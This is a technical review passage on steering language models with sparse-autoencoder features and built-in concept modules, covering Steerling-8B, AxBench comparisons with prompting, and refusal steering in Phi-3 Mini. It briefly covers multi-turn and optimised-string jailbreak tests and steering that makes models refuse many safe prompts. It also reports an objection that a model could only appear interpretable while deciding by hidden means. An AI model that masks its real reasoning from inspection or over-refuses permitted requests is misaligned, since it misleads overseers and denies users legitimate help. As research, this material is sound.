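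Later work on medical triage shows that a concept can be detectable in a model's activations even when related words rank low in its logits. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. Yet words such as "911" and "emergency" ranked around 13,000th or lower in the logits at the end of the prompt, even for hazards that the model went on to flag.

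At the highest strength, adding a direction computed from the difference between detected and missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Clamping 20 SAE features changed no answers, but this is weak evidence about what a good SAE could do, because this one was poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 token activations, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, compared with 50 to 100 in Qwen-Scope.

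### How Steerling-8B is built

Guide Labs builds features into the model during training, so they don't have to be found afterward. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The researchers also trained smaller, ordinary next-token models with the same concept module, so the module does not depend on diffusion.

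The module sits between the last layer and the output matrix. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, covers known concepts, which have labels from the start. It is the sum of the concepts' learned directions, each weighted by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, does the same for discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever is left. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, gives the totals as about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

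The output matrix multiplies this sum with no normalisation in between. A known concept with activation k_i and direction K_i therefore adds exactly k_i (K_i · w_v) to the logit of token v. This is a gated logit bias, which the model applies at every position in normal operation.

Since ε is defined as the difference, the three parts would add up to h exactly for any set of concepts, including useless ones. An SAE has the same property once someone adds the reconstruction error back. The concepts' share of the prediction matters more, and training encourages a large share by randomly dropping parts of ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

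The labels come from Atlas, a pipeline that tags short chunks of training text with concepts. A chunk's label doesn't identify which token expresses the concept, so the training loss only requires the concept to be active somewhere in the chunk. A separate loss penalises discovered concepts that duplicate known ones. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's label matched the tokens its direction favours most. After the main training run, the average rating was 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, although no loss had directly trained the directions to favour related tokens.

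### Injecting and suppressing a concept

To inject a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's direction to length one, multiplies it by a strength, and adds it to the vectors at masked positions, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The strength is the target logit shift divided by the concept's largest token projection. In the three-token example, the largest projection is 0.5, so a target of 2 gives a strength of 4. This puts concepts on a common scale, and an operator could calibrate SAE features the same way. But the target accounts only for the direct effect on the logits. The injection starts before the last layer, so the total effect also depends on how later layers transform it.

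Suppression combines a negative injection with a constant logit bias. Subtracting the whole projection would also raise tokens with negative projections. For a concept about academic publishing, Madsen and colleagues found that this promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore subtract only the positive entries:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s · max(0, p_v)

With s = 4, the example's biases become −2.0, −0.4 and 0. Plain subtraction would have given token 3 a boost of 0.8. The rule doesn't depend on anything specific to Steerling and would work equally well with an SAE feature's projection.

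*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes another way to suppress a concept, by removing its contribution inside the concept module. This works like ablation and has no effect where the concept is inactive. The rest of the sum, including the residual ε, has to stay fixed, because recalculating ε afterwards would cancel the edit.

Steering initially worked less well than the design might suggest. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts on the model after its main training run, comparing steering with putting the concept's label and description in the prompt. A language model graded each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any injection strength. The researchers attribute this to the absence of injected directions during training.

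They then added short training phases in which they injected concept directions into the model and trained it to respond. One loss rewarded activating the injected concept, and another rewarded putting probability on the concept's characteristic words. This required new labels for individual tokens, since the chunk labels didn't show where in a chunk the model should respond.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
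|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before extra training, prompted | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before extra training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After extra training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The steering phases account for only part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, extra training without them raised the harmonic mean to 1.09, and adding them raised it to 1.19. The final model's steering score is about the same as the prompting score before the extra training. The means in the table are calculated from average grades, which hides texts that failed on one of the grades. When calculated text by text, the final score is 0.96.

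In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing harmful concepts and imposing the activation pattern of a refusal cut the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The company says this beat fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples. The test used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure how useful the model remains. Imposing a refusal's activations could make the model refuse harmless questions just as readily.

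### Comparison with other models

The table gives average benchmark scores from Madsen and colleagues for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. The compute figures come from Guide Labs' own summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The two score columns average different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | After instruction tuning |
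|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

As a base model, Steerling-8B beats two older models that used about twice its compute, but DeepSeek 7B is ahead of it after instruction tuning. LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B as a base model and 21 points higher after instruction tuning. Differences in data and training could explain much of that gap, so the table can't isolate how much the concept module hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training smaller models with and without the module, and found a small performance penalty that did not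 grow with compute.

### Do the labelled concepts drive the output?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. The model could learn to activate the right labels while making its decisions some other way, and so only appear interpretable.

The architecture partly addresses this objection, because a concept's activation feeds directly into the logits and changing it changes them. But the decisive information could still reach the logits through the residual or the discovered concepts, which have no labels. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module supplies 88% of the total size of the logit contributions. That figure counts known and discovered concepts together, so it could be high even if most of the contribution came from discovered concepts.

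Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues left it out of a smaller model, performance fell enough that they decided to keep it.

A known concept can also encode information beyond its label. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage and give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit it, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during the main training run, which left less room for other information in the activations. They later phased this out because no correct labels are available when the model is answering users.

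Basu and colleagues independently tested Steerling-8B on 132 hazardous cases written by a physician. It detected 47 and missed 85. The researchers then overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best fixed setting, which turned these concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 of the correct detections into misses. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hazard concepts had almost the same average activation in detected cases (0.053) as in missed cases (0.051), so they carried little information about the decision.

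This supports the objection for triage, but the overrides may have had even less effect than the counts indicate. Basu and colleagues sampled the original answers at temperature 1, and they specify non-random decoding only for their tests on Qwen. If Steerling's answers were sampled again with no override, and each hazard had the same 36% chance of being detected, about 31 misses would become detections and about 30 detections would become misses. The result for random concepts is close to this. The study also changed activations only inside the concept module. It did not try injection at earlier layers, which is the method Guide Labs used to get its steering scores.

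## AxBench and its replies: does feature steering beat a prompt?

Louapre's system prompt beat the steered model, but that test covered a single concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of comparison on 500 concepts at each of four places in two models, and prompting won by a wide margin. Several later papers argue that the benchmark treated SAEs unfairly. They report much higher SAE scores, although part of the increase comes from changes to the test. None of them shows steering with a single feature beating a prompt on AxBench.

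### How AxBench scores a method

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each steered at two layers. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and the concepts are the labels that Neuronpedia lists for their features, so each concept comes with a feature to steer. This seems to favour SAEs, but only if the label describes what the feature does when amplified. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the labels, and Wu and colleagues note that they lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. One label in the larger collection is "error messages related to system calls and file operations", a topic that would be out of place in an ordinary answer.

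For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday requests at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini gives every answer the same three grades that Louapre used, from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is again their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. In one of their examples, with an alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. In another, with a China feature turned up, Gemma was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall.

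Five of the ten requests serve to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five give the reported score.

The prompting baseline is fairly strong. A language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept even where it seems out of place. The prompt sometimes includes examples, and it goes before each request. The trained methods learn from 144 short texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. Generating these texts cost less than a cent per concept. Difference-in-means steers with the difference between the average activations on the two halves. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains edits to its activations.

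| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | All four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |

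Prompting works much better on the larger model, but SAE steering barely improves. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, so its lead is less clear-cut than the averages suggest.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues ignored the Neuronpedia label and picked the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the SAE's concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it didn't improve steering. An operator who wants to both monitor a concept and steer towards it may therefore need a different feature for each job.

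### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation based on the difference between input features, which mainly respond to a pattern in the text, and output features, which mainly make certain tokens more likely. Their input and output scores both start from the 20 tokens that rank highest in the feature's token projection.

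The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also among those 20. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without the feature turned up by a large factor. In each run, they find which of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest as the next token, and note its rank r and its probability p. With V for the size of the vocabulary:

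P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by less than 1%. The output score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the token the feature promotes most. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU and needs no labelled texts.

A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it didn't produce the concept, and stronger steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A hair feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steered at a suitable strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

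Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. High input scores are common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in the layers between tend to score low on both. The few features that score high on both often produce words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature gave sentences full of "lenses".

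They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with low output scores. The bottom three rows are Wu and colleagues' own figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
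| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' unfiltered ones. Compared with their own unfiltered features, filtering improves the result by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was present without filtering.

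Arad and colleagues suggest that different requests or an unstable judge could explain this. They drew their own requests and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They also averaged each grade over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both a score of 0. Averaging first gives grades of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score, so filtered SAEs may not have overtaken ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

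The filter also removes concepts from the test, while the prompting score covers every concept. In the sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of features. For an operator who needs one particular concept, a low output score is mainly a warning that the feature may steer poorly, and that warning is sometimes wrong. For example, the Eiffel Tower feature would probably have failed the filter because its token projection is unrelated to the concept.

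### Labels from Stack Exchange

In their May 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen's main change was to replace Neuronpedia's labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature counts as predicting a tag if it fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored how well features matched tags using F1, which combines precision and recall, adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. They dropped features with an output score below 0.001 and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

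They steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping features at layers 17 and 32. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and chose among them by cross-validation on 20 requests. With labels from several of the forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA score, which is about 0.59 on this model and more than three times the original SAE score. The paper plots these scores but does not list them.

Prompting was among the baselines and stayed ahead, so the "simple baselines" in the title do not include it. The two methods scored nearly the same on the concept grade, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and in answering the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

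In control experiments, they steered 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels. The results largely matched AxBench's, so the new steering procedure alone probably explains little. The features that their pipeline selected steered better than random ones even under the old labels, which suggests that the choice of features matters. However, prompting also scored higher with the new labels, because a label like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than most Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, perhaps because the other selection steps had already removed most of the features it would have removed.

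Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench applied one strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues describe in the AxBench paper how they chose the strength separately for each concept. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on 15 answers per strength instead of five, which makes a bad choice less likely. Clamping probably didn't cause the improvement, since Wu and colleagues scored only 0.088 with it, about half of what they got by adding.

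The judge also made some mistakes. It gave a score of 0 for the concept when a feature labelled "training" made Gemma draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs, so how well the method works may also depend on the model.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

An operator has to choose an SAE before using the labels of its features. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench's three grades.

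The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (Kendall's tau, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. For SAEs with 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

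Wang and colleagues then selected the features that steer best in each SAE and report that the correlation vanished (−0.07). But this figure is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features.

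### What counts as equal strength

AxBench tests each method at its own best strength. Researchers can instead compare two interventions at equal strength, but they can define "equal" in several ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the choice of definition can change the result.

They used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". For a fixed group of SAE features, they took the difference in feature activations between the two sentences, decoded it into a vector and added it to the model's activations on one of them. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the other sentence's word. They computed the feature activations both with the SAE's encoder and with a slower least-squares fit to the same decoder directions. The two methods give vectors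 that differ in direction and length, so the researchers rescaled the second vector before comparing them.

One rescaling gave both vectors the same total norm, and the other gave them the same effect on the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's vector succeeded 175 times. With equal norms, the least-squares vector failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one other. With equal KL divergence, both vectors succeeded on the same 175 inputs.

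On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the norm separately at each token gave the closest agreement, so equal KL divergence is not always the better match. An operator also couldn't use KL divergence to set strengths before serving, because it requires running the model on each input with and without steering. Zhang and colleagues tested only the next word in short templates, and the encoder's vector is a reference point, not a correct answer. Still, 11 changed outcomes out of 175 are enough to matter when two methods are close, though far too few to explain the gap between SAEs and prompting on AxBench.

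### Features, labels, strength or scoring

Wang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence on feature selection. They scored SAEs with and without it, using the same judge and rules.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score multiplied the average by 1.7 to 1.8 in all three models, close to the 1.9 that Arad and colleagues found at layer 20. Part of this gain may come from the remaining concepts being easier, since discarding a feature also discards its concept.

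The last row uses a measure that Wang and colleagues introduced. It is the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens when the feature is turned up. Because the measure doesn't use the token projection, it could also pick out a feature like the Eiffel Tower one. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply between 13% and 41%.

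The choice of features can nearly double an SAE's score. Scoring probably explains most of the rise at layer 31 in Arad and colleagues' results, but none of the rise in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Labels matter in Jørgensen and Hansen's results, but nobody has measured by how much, and simpler labels help prompting too. The evidence that a better search for steering strength matters is the weakest. The highest SAE score on Gemma-2-9B in these tables, 0.546, is about half the prompting score.

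### Newer comparisons with prompting

One reason for the gap may be that steering applies the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They then trained steering vectors whose strength depends on the activation at each token, using prompted answers as the target. These vectors compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. An operator could vary an SAE feature's strength in the same way, though the vectors in the paper are not SAE features.

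Other studies find that whether steering beats prompting depends on the task. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting was better overall, and steering matched or beat it only for the most broadly defined behaviours. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box, but that steering gave stronger control for safety and for giving plain answers. Steering only the first one to five tokens often kept much of the effect and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

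Two of the newer studies use SAE features or similar ones. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested an automatic feature-steering method called Auto Steer on Llama models. On the 8B model, Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did (3.33 against 2.98), but only prompting kept task performance at the level of the unmodified model.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, combined 100 SAE features into one vector, chosen to bring the features' firing rates closer to those in a set of target texts. The task was to write a given kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, the combined vector beat a prompt for five of the seven kinds. However, Morise tried many steering strengths on the test topics and reports the best result, while a prompt has no strength to tune. The method also needs thousands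 of example texts for each kind of question, whereas a prompt needs one sentence, although the model has to process that sentence with every request.

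## Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini: what a safety gain costs

AxBench grades whether a steered answer is fluent and does what the user asked, but not whether steering has made the model worse at unrelated tasks. An operator would need to know that before steering live traffic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. When they turned up a feature for refusal, the model refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones and scored much lower on general knowledge and school mathematics.

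### Finding the refusal feature

The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6 of 32. They chose that layer because its SAE had a far lower training loss than those at the other layers they tried. To find candidate features, they gave the model one plainly harmful request and listed the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each one to 12 on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, some disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios.

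Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts. Only eight of the 52 features raised the refusal rate by more than five points, and 39 didn't raise it at all, although they had all fired during a refusal. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising the rate to 97%, and O'Brien and colleagues used it for their main tests. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the Wild Guard results below, so those results are probably a little too good.

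### More refusals of every kind

The main tests clamp the feature to 10 or 12 at every token and add the reconstruction error back. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process. In the multi-turn test, an attacking model starts with harmless questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

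| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
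| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The multi-turn scores are too noisy to rank steering against the system prompt. An appendix reports a different attack success rate, 71.2%, for what appears to be the same prompt, although the single-turn scores are identical. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge.

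On Wild Guard, a clamp of 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 35. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 incoming prompts were unsafe, steering would add about 32 correct refusals and 3,400 wrong ones. It would probably cause fewer wrong refusals on ordinary traffic, because some of Wild Guard's safe prompts imitate attacks, but the ratio of correct to wrong refusals would still be poor.

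Part of the problem is the choice of feature. The search ranked features by how many unsafe prompts they made the model refuse, which favours a feature that makes it refuse everything. With the runner-up, feature 20528, clamped at 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe prompts and 19.5% of safe ones, a larger increase for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

Gentler steering was enough against attacks that append a machine-optimised string to the prompt. Clamping both features to 4 cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 13%, while MMLU scores fell by three points and GSM8K scores rose by two. However, the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker with access to the steered model might find strings that work better.

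### Why unrelated answers got worse

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so its scores fell because it got more questions wrong. On MMLU it chose C far more often than any other letter, and its accuracy fell in every subject category. In one GSM8K problem, three quarters of a building's 120 units were occupied, and the model answered that 270 were empty instead of 30.

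Using the SAE's reconstruction without changing any feature lowered MMLU by only two points and raised GSM8K by three, so the SAE itself doesn't explain the drop in performance either.

One possible cause is that the feature does more than its label suggests. To test whether it was present in harmless text, the researchers multiplied its value instead of clamping it, since multiplication has no effect where the value is zero. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU by one point. Multiplying by 500 lowered it to 1.8%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. The feature's value is therefore nonzero on ordinary exam questions. The researchers' wording suggests that they multiplied before TopK selected the active features. If so, the original value may have been too small for the feature to count as active.

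Anthropic had already found such spillover when it steered 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. However, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in nine categories with little loss of capability. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) uses a feature's statistics to try to predict how consistently it will act and how far its effects will spread.

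The loss isn't specific to refusal, though. O'Brien and colleagues also found a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, and steering with it could lower the benchmark scores even more. When a user asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model talked about Kant. This is evidence that the loss comes from the steering method rather than from a special connection between refusal and general ability.

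Steering too strongly is the problem with the most evidence. Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 in Phi-3 Mini increased refusals of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard by five points, but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B, and their results for one refusal feature show that performance can drop suddenly as strength increases.

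| Clamp in Llama | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

With steering set to 1.5, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 points, while its MMLU score fell by about two points and its GSM8K score did not fall. Between 2.5 and 3.0, the GSM8K score collapsed while refusals barely changed. An operator who checked only MMLU would have missed the collapse.

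Steering may lower GSM8K scores more than MMLU scores because it disturbs every token of an answer. An MMLU answer is a few tokens long, but a mathematics answer that shows its working has many. The clamp also changes how the model processes the question. Anthropic listed this as a weakness of its own experiments and proposed steering only the response rather than every token. Testing both methods on Phi-3 Mini would show how much of the loss comes from steering the question.

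The layer may also matter. Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores are mostly in the last third of a model, but layer 6 is in the first third.

### Steering only when a classifier fires

Conditional steering changes the model's activations only when a condition is met. O'Brien and colleagues used Wild Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to label each prompt. If the label was "unsafe", they clamped feature 22373 to 12. Otherwise the request bypassed the SAE.

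This avoided most of the side effects of constant steering. The model refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts and 9.1% of safe ones on Wild Guard, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. The refusal rate for unsafe prompts was ten points lower than with constant steering because the classifier missed some of those prompts.

The test favours the method, because the people who built the classifier also built the benchmark, and the same classifier judged which answers were refusals. The test also covered only single prompts. In a gradual attack, each message may look harmless, so the trigger might not fire until late in the conversation, if at all.

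An operator who has such a classifier could also send a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. That would stop at least as many unsafe requests as steering, since even a clamp of 12 doesn't always produce a refusal. Steering makes more sense for prompts on which the classifier is unsure, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, because a steered model can still answer if the request is harmless.

The trigger could also be another feature, as Anthropic mentions. This avoids a second model but requires running the SAE on every request. If the trigger fires partway through an answer, the keys and values already in the cache remain unsteered.

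### When a lower score means the model didn't stop

A lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) steered two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen output language, using features that fire more on that language than on five others. When the prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence without naming the target language, steering produced the right language about 92% of the time, compared with about 97% for an unsteered prompt that named it.

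Steered translations scored between a fifth and just over half as high as prompted ones on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Zwirner and colleagues found that most of the translations were correct, but that the steered models kept generating text afterward, sometimes long runs of digits. A stop rule in the serving engine might recover part of the loss, though some of it comes from translation errors, such as a German example that opens with "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag".

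In a second test, Llama read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language.

| Language and method | Answers in the right language | Correct among those | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, steered | 38% | 71% | 27% |
| German, prompted | 36% | 75% | 27% |
| German, both | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish, steered | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Spanish, prompted | 29% | 62% | 18% |
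| Spanish, both | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese, steered | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| Chinese, prompted | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Chinese, both | 96% | 57% | 55% |

Among answers in the right language, accuracy was four to seven percentage points lower with steering than with prompting. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only 100 questions per language and some percentages were based on as few as 20 answers. Combining the two methods produced a much larger gain. But the prompt was a short note in brackets and the model had no instruction tuning, so a chat model might not need steering. The researchers also tried three features per language and reported the best.

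### CorrSteer: one feature per layer

O'Brien and colleagues found their feature with one prompt and then tested the candidates by clamping them. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, automate the search using a benchmark with right and wrong answers. The model answers each question while the SAEs record its feature activations on the generated tokens. For each feature, the method takes the highest activation in the answer, z, and computes its correlation with the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

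r = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z) · Var(y))

The main version, CorrSteer-A, takes the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. It adds each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the feature's average activation on correct answers, which keeps the steering strength near values that occur naturally. Steering begins at the last token of the prompt, so the model processes nearly all of the question without steering. In conference slides, Cho and colleagues (2026) put the overhead of adding these precomputed vectors at under 0.1%.

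CorrSteer-S uses only the best feature across all layers. CorrSteer-P starts from the same features as CorrSteer-A but tests them on held-out questions and drops those that don't improve on the unsteered model. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, with standard deviations over random seeds where they are large. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and its column shows the share that the model refused.

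| Method | MMLU | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.2% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| CorrSteer-S | 53.0% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| CorrSteer-A | 55.5% | 73.8% ± 8.8 | 40.3% ± 24.4 |
| CorrSteer-P | 54.7% | 66.1% ± 20.2 | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% | – | 47.0% |

Cho and colleagues describe the method as correlation followed by a causal test, but their headline gains, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from CorrSteer-A, which omits the test of individual features. Testing seems to have mattered most on GSM8K, where the average and spread of CorrSteer-A's three runs are about what two normal runs and one collapsed run would give.

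To measure harm, they define a side-effect ratio:

SER = answers that changed for the worse / all answers that changed

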